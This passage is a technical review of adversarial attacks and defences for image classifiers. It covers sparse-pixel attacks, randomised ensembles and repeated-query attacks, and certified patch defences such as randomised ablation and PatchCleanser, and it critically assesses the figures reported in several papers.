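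Later attacks that choose locations mostly rely on gradients. *GreedyPixel* (2025) ranks pixels by the size of the loss gradient, which it computes on a substitute network when the target's gradients are unavailable. It alters the pixels in descending order and stops once the predicted label is wrong. With the target's gradients, this order should reduce the number of changed pixels, at least while the loss stays close to linear. The ranking can become outdated because changing some pixels alters the gradients of the rest.

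*MS-GAGA* (2025), which attacks detectors of AI-generated images, multiplies each PGD step by a saliency map. The map is the absolute gradient of the loss, and its stated purpose is to concentrate the change on influential pixels. But PGD's step uses the sign of the gradient, and

$$\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)\cdot|g_i| = g_i.$$

If the attacker recomputes the map at every step, the method is ordinary gradient ascent without taking the sign of the gradient. It changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient, so the map weights the perturbation and is not a mask in the sense of Dia and colleagues.

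Gradient rankings can also mislead. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who may change at most $k$ pixels but may give each one any value, whereas Dia and colleagues' attacker may change any number of pixels, but each only slightly. In the $k$-pixel setting, the random search Sparse-RS picks pixels and their new values at random and keeps changes that help. On networks adversarially trained against sparse attacks, it failed on 35% to 61% of images, while a gradient-based attack failed on 75% to 84%.

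Random choice did better here because the attacker could try many choices and keep the good ones. The random masks in Dia and colleagues' comparison were drawn without such a search, which makes them a much weaker baseline. A stronger one would draw many random masks of the same density and keep the one that raised the loss most.

The 2026 paper combines both approaches in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search. The attack ranks pixels by gradient and proposes new ones with enough randomness to avoid relying on the top of the ranking. It accepts a proposal only if it improves the loss. It relies more on the ranking when dropping pixels, because the contribution of a pixel already in use is often easier to judge than the predicted gain from a new one.

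An attacker can also start with a successful adversarial image and reduce the number of changed pixels. *RLGPA* (2026) does this using only the classifier's labels. It restores groups of pixels to their original values, provided the classifier still gets the image wrong, and uses reinforcement learning to choose how to group the pixels and how large to make the groups. Finding the smallest set of changed pixels is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so attackers settle for a small set they can find within a limited number of queries.

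For a deterministic classifier, this kind of restoration never turns a successful attack into a failed one, because each accepted image is still adversarial. If it were applied to the full attack on Dia and colleagues' adversarially trained network, accuracy would stay at 30.60%, compared with 33.32% for the uncertainty mask. Comparing how many pixels each method changes at its own success rate would then show whether uncertainty helps. *RLGPA*, *GreedyPixel* and Gradient-guided Random Search search for small sets of pixels without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

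### Using an uncertainty map to remove or repair regions

A defender could try to reverse the process by computing the uncertainty map of a received image, erasing the uncertain regions and classifying the rest. But Dia and colleagues' attacker measures uncertainty to choose where to attack, and the attack may have changed that uncertainty by the time the defender measures it. If PGD lowers uncertainty, as it did in Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the defender may keep the altered regions.

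An attacker can also target the uncertainty map. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, say that attacks that lower the uncertainty estimate can easily evade detectors that rely on it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) manipulated the variance of a dropout network's predictions over ten passes. Attacking the ordinary softmax confidence disrupted this variance more than attacking the variance directly. An attacker may therefore not need to know which uncertainty measure the defender uses. If similar attacks work on a map of uncertainty by image region, they could make the defender erase the object and keep the perturbation.

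Erasing regions makes little sense against an attack that changes every pixel, because no clean region remains. It makes more sense against adversarial patches, which leave most of the image untouched. Several patch defences locate and remove regions, but they mostly look for signs of a patch instead of measuring the classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

*PAD* (2024) combines two maps of image properties that tend to mark patches. A general segmentation model divides the image into regions, and the defence blacks out any region that overlaps the combined map enough. The defence needs no examples of known attacks for training. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) locates a suspected patch from edges that don't match their surroundings and areas that strongly affect the prediction, then fills it in.

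Filling in an erased region can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) removes outlying regions and reconstructs them with an image generator. On ImageNet photographs with ten different patches, reconstruction improved top-3 accuracy by 16% compared with removal alone. Top-3 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the three most probable, so it is more lenient than robust accuracy.

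*Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (2023) presents the closest defensive counterpart to an uncertainty mask. It trains a segmentation network to give each pixel a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the pixel belongs to an adversarial patch. Its uncertainty is about where the patch is, whereas Dia and colleagues' uncertainty is about the image's label. A classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label while a separate localiser assigns high confidence to the patch's location.

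A segmentation network predicts a class for every pixel, and the entropy of each prediction gives a map of the network's uncertainty. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) passes this map to a small classifier, which decides whether the image is adversarial. The method classifies the image as a whole and does not mark regions for removal. To use it for repair, a defender would have to show that high entropy coincides with the altered pixels, even when the attacker computes gradients through both the segmentation network and the detector.

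## What randomness can gain, and what repeated attempts take back

Randomness can put an attacker at a disadvantage if they must commit to an altered image before the defence makes its random draw. Suppose a defender tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers, and an attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation. Whichever classifier the attacker targets, the attack fails half the time.

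*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a version small enough to work out by hand. Each "image" is a number, and the attacker can move it by up to 1. Half the data lie at 0 and are labelled −1. The rest are labelled +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. Classifier A answers +1 below −1/2 and −1 elsewhere, while classifier B answers +1 above 1/2 and −1 elsewhere.

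Under attack, each classifier alone misclassifies every point. Against A, the attacker moves 0 to −1 and −1 to 0, and A already misclassifies 1. If a coin toss picks the classifier, the attacker can move a point at 0 left, which fools only A, or right, which fools only B, so half of these attacks fail. The attacker can still move the points at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers output the label −1, which is wrong for these points. The risk, or share of errors, falls from 1 to 3/4.

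The coin toss beats A and B, but it doesn't beat every deterministic classifier. One that always answers −1 is wrong only on the +1 half of the data, so its risk is 1/2.

### What the theorems assume

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for every deterministic classifier $h_1$ there is a better random mixture. To build it, they find the best attack on $h_1$, choose $h_2$ as the best answer to that attack, and use $h_1$ with probability α and $h_2$ otherwise. The theorem covers two classes and an attacker who does not randomise. It also assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty, such as λ for each image they alter, which represents limited queries or the risk of detection.

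The defender's guaranteed gain depends on the fee, λ. The theorem requires $1-\alpha$, the share of $h_2$, to be smaller than both λ and $1-\lambda$. An attack that fools only $h_2$ then succeeds too rarely to justify the fee, so the attacker does not attempt it. An image that once gave the attacker $1-\lambda$ still gives at least $\alpha-\lambda$, so the defender gains at most $1-\alpha$, which is less than λ. The guaranteed gain therefore approaches zero as the fee does.

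Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, neither side loses anything by choosing its random strategy first. There are therefore approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. This does not prove that randomness lowers the risk, because the best deterministic classifier might do equally well.

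With two classes it always can, as Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show. A short argument explains why. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers +1, and let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 whenever $q(x) > t$. Suppose that an image has the label +1 and that the attacker can push $q$ down to $m$. The random classifier then errs with probability $1-m$, while $h_t$ errs if $t \ge m$. For a threshold $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this also has probability $1-m$. The same holds for images with the label −1, so

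$$\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt = R(\text{random classifier}),$$

where $R$ is the risk under attack. At least one threshold must do as well as the average. In the example with numbers, thresholds below 1/2 give a risk of 1. Higher ones give the classifier that always answers −1, with a risk of 1/2, and the average is 3/4.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. The equality no longer holds when the attacker faces a penalty, because the penalty is the same whether an attack has an even chance of causing an error or is certain to cause one. The deterministic classifier may also lie outside the set the defender used to build the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the larger set that contains it, both for random ensembles and for noise on inputs or weights.

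With three classes, randomness can help even when the attacker faces no penalty for attacking. Suppose there are three equally likely images, one per class, and the attacker can make any two of them identical, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give two identical images the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. It can therefore protect only one of the three images, and its risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability, which gives a risk of 1/2. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such cases for discrete data, and conclude that randomisation can be crucial with many classes.

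A random ensemble is also cheaper to run than an average, because it uses only one network per image. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for such ensembles to be useful. For two equally likely classifiers with risks $r_A$ and $r_B$, let $s$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. The ensemble's risk is

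$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_A + r_B - s),$$

which is lower than both individual risks only if $s > |r_A - r_B|$. Adding a much weaker network therefore does harm unless its weaknesses are very different. Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that a random ensemble is never worse than its worst member, whereas an ensemble that averages its members' scores can be worse than all of them.

### Attacks on real mixtures

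Pinot and colleagues built a mixture for CIFAR-10 that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time. The rest of the time it used a second network, trained on adversarial images made against the first. They report that the mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

The 55% can't be the mixture's true robust accuracy if its first network is as weak as the baseline. An attacker could target only the first network, and even if the second then made no mistakes, accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. If the first network is that weak, the attack used on the mixture was weaker than an attack on one of its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag later wrote that earlier random ensembles proved more vulnerable than their designers had claimed, and according to *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023),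 existing attacks are poorly suited to mixtures.

### DRIFT

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) try to create a set of classifiers that no single perturbation can fool all at once. They place four small learned filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and draw one at random for each image. They train the filters to keep clean accuracy high, with a penalty for similarity between the gradients that pass through different filters. They also train on adversarial images made against the unfiltered classifier.

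They argue that an attack on one filter will rarely transfer to another if the gradients differ. But an attacker with full knowledge can attack all four filters together. If the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between their sum and each gradient is 1/2. A small step along the sum therefore raises all four losses, each by about half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. Different gradients slow the attack, but they don't rule out a single perturbation that works against all four filters.

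The main tests used PGD with EOT, averaging five draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique also varied the number of draws against a vision transformer that had 80.48% clean accuracy:

| Perturbation budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time, so most steps of the main attack missed at least one filter. Using each filter once would take four gradient computations instead of five and give the exact average over the filters. The 38.57% accuracy is already below the 43.1% that an adversarially trained transformer kept under AutoAttack at the same budget in the earlier ImageNet comparison, although the test images differ.

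Without the penalties on similar gradients, the transformer's accuracy under the five-draw attack was 8.47%, compared with 56.74% for the full method. The penalties clearly make that attack less effective. But they also make an average over five random draws a less accurate estimate of the exact average, so only a test with the exact average would show how much robustness they add.

Guesmi and Shafique cite a smooth plot of the loss around an image as evidence against gradient masking. The plot covers steps of up to 3/255 along two random directions of unit length. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 4/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of about 6, roughly 500 times the longest step plotted, so the plot covers almost none of the region that PGD searches.

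### Resubmitting the same image

The arguments for mixtures give the attacker one attempt. If an image fools a random classifier with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 0.88. In the three-class example, each image fools the random classifier half the time, so two attempts succeed on 3/4 of images, more than the 2/3 that the best deterministic classifier fails on. Against DRIFT, an image that fools just one of the four filters succeeds within ten attempts 94% of the time.

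Two defences with the same average accuracy on a single draw can differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. Suppose both have 90% accuracy under attack. In one, the attack always succeeds on a tenth of the images and never on the rest, so accuracy is still 90% after 20 attempts. In the other, every image has a 10% chance of causing an error on each attempt, so only 12% of images are classified correctly in all 20. A tester should therefore record how often the attack succeeds on each image.

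Guarantees for a single draw also weaken when an attacker can try repeatedly. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove that if a classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $a$ raises the probability of an error by at most $2\Phi(a/2\sigma)-1$. When $a$ and σ are both 0.5, the increase is at most 38 percentage points. An image with a 10% error rate before the attack then has an error rate of at most 48% on one draw, but the chance of at least one error in five independent draws can be as high as 96%.

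Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the Nag Factor. To exploit it, an attacker needs only the label returned on each attempt, not gradients or scores. They measured the effect on randomised smoothing with CIFAR-10, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. Accuracy fell with repeated attempts when the defence used fresh noise each time, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies. It stayed the same when the defence reused the same noise. The test images had no adversarial perturbation, so the defence's own noise caused these errors.

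### Making a random defence deterministic

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether defences lose robustness when the noise is fixed. Under PGD, randomised smoothing did equally well with fixed and fresh noise once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image. A defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how much an image resembles the training data, also performed almost identically with either kind of noise.

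DiffPure lost more accuracy, falling from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. With two alternating patterns its accuracy was 83%, and with three it matched the result for fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step. But an attacker who knows all three patterns could average over them exactly, so three patterns should be much easier to attack than endless fresh noise. The 88% more likely reflects a weak attack, and later tests of diffusion purification found far lower accuracy.

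A deterministic version is also easier to check. Lucas and colleagues search a grid of perturbations that combine one to six fixed directions, then run PGD within the same small space. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On a network with the discontinuous activation that earlier attackers had broken, PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%, which exposes gradient masking.

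Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove that a fixed set of draws can preserve robustness. The defender draws $t$ sets of random numbers in advance, keeps them, and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. With high probability, the vote is right on nearly all images for which no allowed perturbation pushes the single-draw error probability above $1/2-\eta$. It is enough to take

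$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of altered images available to the attacker and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The attacker may know every draw, so the vote has to work for all altered images at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each. With η = 0.1, the formula asks for about 87 million draws.

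Ahmadi and colleagues tested a vote among 11 adversarially trained networks, each with its own fixed random filters. At 8/255, the vote had 63.02% accuracy under PGD and 66.96% under AutoAttack. The original defence, which votes over 30 fresh draws, had 62.49% and 65.91%. Fixing the draws did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but the theorem gives no guarantee for 11 networks. Both defences were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that neither was tested against its strongest attack.

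### Choosing when to draw

The same source of randomness can suit one attacker and fail against another, depending on how the defender uses it:

| Deployment | Attacker it hinders | Attacker it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each query | Someone with a single attempt | Someone who can resubmit an image and needs one error |
| One secret draw, kept fixed | Someone who knows only the distribution and has no query access | Someone who can query the system, or reuse an image that once worked |
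| Published draw | Nobody, as far as the randomness goes | Someone who runs PGD on the known network |
| Average over many fresh draws | Someone who resubmits images in the hope of an unlucky draw | Someone who attacks the average prediction |

A fresh draw suits a system in which a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, such as a locked account. With a fixed secret draw, resubmitting the same image doesn't help the attacker, but the draw protects little if networks with different draws share the same weaknesses. Luo and colleagues' fixed masks had this problem, since attacks built on a substitute network with a different mask worked almost as well as those built on one with the same mask. A published draw is known to attackers, but it lets anyone test the exact system in use.

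Averaging makes predictions more stable, whether they are right or wrong. With two classes, a majority vote over 101 draws reduces an error probability of 0.4 per draw to about 0.02, but raises one of 0.6 to about 0.98. Even at 0.02, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is about 33%. Every prediction also requires 101 passes through the network.

### Random noise and attacks that use queries

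Fresh noise has a clearer use against attackers who learn from a system's scores. Such an attacker estimates the slope of the score by comparing its values before and after changing the image by a small step of size $\mu$. If each score contains independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s/\mu$ from that noise, which is large when the step is small. Averaging over repeated queries reduces this noise, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

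Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared random defences with two deterministic ones that alter the returned scores, the earlier AAA and their own Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD). GCD keeps the predicted label but changes the probabilities to lead the attacker in a poor direction. The table gives the share of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that succeeded within 1,000 queries, so lower figures are better for the defender. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.05, or 12.75/255.

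| Defence | Square Attack, $\ell_\infty$ | Square Attack, $\ell_2$ | SignAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | BruSLeAttack, $\ell_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 87.76% | 98.97% | 79.78% |
| Noise on the image | 80.52% | 24.92% | 66.49% | 82.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 64.09% | 20.98% | 38.83% | 68.6% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 47.31% | 12.76% | 21.06% | 51.77% |
| AAA (deterministic) | 43.41% | 9.77% | 32.09% | 66.78% |
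| GCD (deterministic) | 30.71% | 4.15% | 14.53% | 38.59% |

Random noise slows most of these attacks, but adding noise to the image did not help against BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. GCD did better than all three random defences in these four tests, so a defence doesn't have to be unpredictable to hinder attackers who rely on scores.

Javeri and colleagues also adapted Square Attack to the defences on an ImageNet transformer. One version averaged ten answers, and the other, PendulumAttack, reversed direction when progress stalled. The more successful of the two worked on 40.53% of images with AAA, 36.19% with random scaling and 30.12% with GCD. But the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images with GCD on the same transformer. If the adapted attacks used the same budget, GCD's lead over random scaling is only about two points when each defence faces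 the stronger attack. Averaging also gains nothing against a deterministic system, which gives the same answer ten times, and may waste queries.

GCD gives honest users wrong probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.26 for noise on the logits. GCD also never changes the predicted label, so it does not protect against an attacker who uses only labels or who transfers images from another network.

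## Masks with guarantees against patches and few-pixel changes

Masking is suited to defending against attackers who can alter only some of the pixels. If a mask hides all of the altered pixels, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the attack can't affect the network's output. This doesn't hold when the attacker can change every pixel slightly, because the pixels left visible may also have been altered. Xu and colleagues' vote over randomly masked cells was tested against attacks of that kind and came with no proof of robustness.

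The defender doesn't know which pixels the attacker changed, so a single mask is not enough. Instead, the defender can classify many copies of the image, each with different randomly chosen pixels hidden, or use a fixed set of masks that covers every place a patch could be. With either method, the defender can prove for some images that no attack within the budget will change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that a system classifies correctly with such a proof. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and at most as high as accuracy under any particular attack.

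### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep $k$ of an image's $d$ pixels, chosen at random, and hide the rest. A network trained on such images classifies many copies, and the most common class wins. Suppose that the attacker has changed $r$ pixels. Of the $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the visible pixels, $\binom{d-r}{k}$ avoid all the changed ones, so the probability that at least one changed pixel stays visible is

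$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

When no changed pixel is visible, the network receives exactly what it would have received from the clean image and gives the same answer. The attack can affect only the other draws, which have a total probability of Δ. If the top class has probability $p$ on the clean image, it therefore has at least $p-\Delta$ on the altered one, and it keeps its majority if

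$$p > \tfrac{1}{2}+\Delta.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. With 75 kept and 5 changed,

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{949\cdot 948\cdot 947\cdot 946\cdot 945}{1024\cdot 1023\cdot 1022\cdot 1021\cdot 1020}\approx 0.317,$$

so a top-class probability above 0.817 is enough. The requirement rises to 0.914 for seven changed pixels and 0.997 for nine. For ten, Δ exceeds 1/2 and no probability is high enough. If the attacker may change every pixel, Δ is 1, however slight the changes.

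There are far too many possible masks to compute $p$ exactly, so the defender must estimate it. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random copies to identify the top class and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 5% chance that the bound is wrong. To certify the image, this lower bound must exceed 1/2 + Δ. If the class wins 8,250 of the 10,000 copies, the bound is about 0.819, which certifies the image against five changed pixels. If it wins 8,200, the bound is about 0.814 and the certificate fails, although the observed share of 0.820 is above the threshold. The certificate applies to the exact vote over all possible masks, which a deployed system can only estimate from samples. That estimate has its own small chance of error, and the system abstains when the result is too close.

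| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified number of changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 16 |

Misclassified images count as failures in the median, so at least half of all CIFAR-10 test images have a certificate for seven changed pixels. The defence lowers accuracy substantially, since the same type of network reaches 93.02% without it. Keeping 150 pixels instead of 75 raises accuracy to 85.22% but lowers the median certificate to four pixels.

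It also helps if the network can tell which pixels are hidden. A method from the same year replaced hidden pixels with random values, and its median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's system. Levine and Feizi also attacked their own MNIST system using only queries, and needed to change a median of 31 pixels to make it err or abstain. The system's true median robustness is therefore between 8 and 31 pixels.

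### Keeping adjacent pixels

Keeping scattered pixels works poorly against a patch because part of the patch is likely to stay visible. With 75 of 1,024 pixels kept, at least one pixel of a 5 × 5 patch stays visible about 85% of the time. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi therefore keep adjacent pixels. On an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch with probability 0.463, compared with 0.25 for a 2 × 2 block.

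The best version of this defence keeps one vertical band of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 band positions, because bands that run off one edge continue at the other, so the system classifies all of them and counts the votes. A patch of width $m$ touches $m+s-1$ of the bands of width $s$, and an attacker can at most move those bands' votes from the leading class to a rival. Each moved vote cuts the lead by two, so the patch cannot change the result if the lead exceeds $2(m+s-1)$ votes, which is 16 for a five-pixel patch and four-pixel bands.

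This system is deterministic, so it needs no allowance for sampling error, and its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every mask. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report 83.82% clean accuracy and 57.58% certified accuracy. On ImageNet, with a 42 × 42 patch, the figures fall to 44.6% and 13.9%, probably because most single bands show too little of a photograph to choose among a thousand classes.

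### Double masking in PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the image instead of most of it, so it can use any ordinary classifier. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask must cover it completely. If the masks are $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, a mask width of $p+s-1$ is enough, because any patch that sticks out beyond one mask lies entirely within the next. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, about 2% of the area, six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart.

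The system then decides as follows:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and add every possible second mask. If all the answers under the two masks match the answer under the first alone, return that label.
3. If no label passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

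The proof requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks. Counting each mask paired with itself, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely and restores the right label, so the masks can't all give the same wrong label in step 1. A wrong label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the right label were in the minority. But then the mask that hides the patch would already have passed step 2, since its label stays correct under every second mask.

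With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain comes from a stronger classifier, but PatchCleanser still certified 53.0% with a ResNet. The defence is slow, at 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but required larger masks and lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

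The guarantee holds only for the patch sizes and shapes that the masks cover, so underestimating the patch size removes it. Overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy somewhat. Two patches that each cover 1% of the image are harder to defend against than one that covers 2%. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against the two patches and 63.2% against the single patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

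A PatchCleanser certificate applies to a clean test image with a known label. In use, the system receives an image that may already contain a patch, and the user may want to know whether the returned label is safe. A natural check is whether all the masked predictions match the unmasked one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check always fails on a certified image after a patch has fooled the underlying classifier, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct prediction. The system still returns the right label but can't certify it.

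MRCert solves this by testing up to four masks at once. Against real attacks using 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, it returned a correct, certified label for 35.1% of the patched images that the underlying classifier got wrong. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. The stricter test lowers certified accuracy on clean images from 63.5% to 57.8%. It also assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the expected size.

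### Training on the defence's own masks

The requirement that the answer stay correct under every pair of masks is hard to meet when a small detail determines the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified almost nothing on a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Their small convolutional network made about 3% errors with a mask at the edge of the image, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test was certified.

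Mask-aware training hides part of every training image with two masks from the defence's own set. Half the time, one of the two comes from the central 4 × 4 positions of the 6 × 6 grid. The decision rule and the certification test stay the same, so the proof still holds.

The patch covers 2.4% of the image, which is 5 × 5 pixels for the small network and 20 × 20 for a ResNet-50 with larger inputs. Saxena and colleagues report these accuracies:

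| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

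For the ResNet-50, mask-aware training raises certified accuracy by 55.2 points and lowers clean accuracy with the defence by 2.4 points. The patches in the last two columns target the undefended network at one random location, so they are a weak test of the defence. Under the strongest possible patch, the defended ResNet-50's accuracy is between 4.8% and 74.6% with normal training, and between 60.0% and 85.7% with mask-aware training. These ranges overlap, so the study shows a large gain in certified accuracy, but not how much the worst-case accuracy improved.

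The only control is normal training, with no hidden regions. Saxena and colleagues call this the original PatchCleanser, but they also note that PatchCleanser's designers fine-tuned their classifiers with Cutout, which hides random squares during training. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved the defence on other images by training with hidden regions. Saxena and colleagues did not train a network on ordinary random squares, or on mask pairs without the preference for the centre, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on using the defence's own masks. They also trained each network only once and tested on 2,000 of the 12,630 available images.

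### Detecting and altering suspicious regions

Defences that locate a patch and alter only that region are faster than those that test hundreds of masked copies, and they leave more of the image visible. But they work only if they find the patch.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke two early defences in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. Local gradient smoothing dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and digital watermarking hides areas where the loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. With a 42 × 42 patch on ImageNet, they kept 78% and 56% accuracy respectively when the attack was not designed around them. When the attacker computed gradients through the defence, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, even though the patch could only go in a corner.

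Later detectors use properties that are harder for an attacker to avoid. Jedi looks for regions whose pixel values have high entropy and uses a small network to complete the outline of the patch. Jedi detects 90% of patches on average, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). An attacker who knows how Jedi works can make the patch less varied, or keep its entropy just below the detection threshold. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue that any detector with a single threshold is brittle for this reason.

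The evidence on whether such attacks work is mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested networks that locate objects in a scene, and reports that adaptive attacks did not defeat Jedi because lowering a patch's entropy also made it less effective. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) attacked image classifiers with patches designed to blend into textured parts of a photograph. They report that these patches evade several defences that look for conspicuous regions.

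STRAP-ViT, from Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (March 2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, works inside a vision transformer. Such a network divides the image into tiles, here 16 pixels wide, and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. The defence turns each token into a probability distribution $p$ and compares it with the average distribution $q$ for the same position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

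$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\right]-\tfrac{1}{2}H[p]-\tfrac{1}{2}H[q].$$

This has the same form as the mutual information of two sampled networks, but it compares tokens rather than predictions, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. The defence selects the most unusual tokens, usually two to eight out of about 200, and applies a random selection of three transformations to them in random order. The transformations limit the size of each token's values, shrink them towards a fixed point, or pass them through a softmax.

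On ImageNet, a 40 × 40 patch reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and STRAP-ViT restored it to 78.8%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare this with 62.1% for PatchCleanser and 70.6% for local gradient smoothing. But PatchCleanser's figure is a guaranteed minimum against every possible 32 × 32 patch, while 78.8% is the accuracy under one existing attack. The figure for local gradient smoothing also leaves out the attack that had reduced that defence's accuracy to 14%.

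The results also contain errors. One top-5 accuracy is listed as 100.3%, and the figures for an attack with two, three and four patches are all identical to those for a different attack with one patch, tested at three sizes.

Transforming a few tokens may leave much of the patch untouched. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider transforming half of the patch sufficient, based on the attacks they studied. A 40 × 40 patch has 1,600 pixels and a token's tile has 256, so transforming even half takes at least four tokens. The untransformed part still reaches the network, so the proof for masks doesn't apply.

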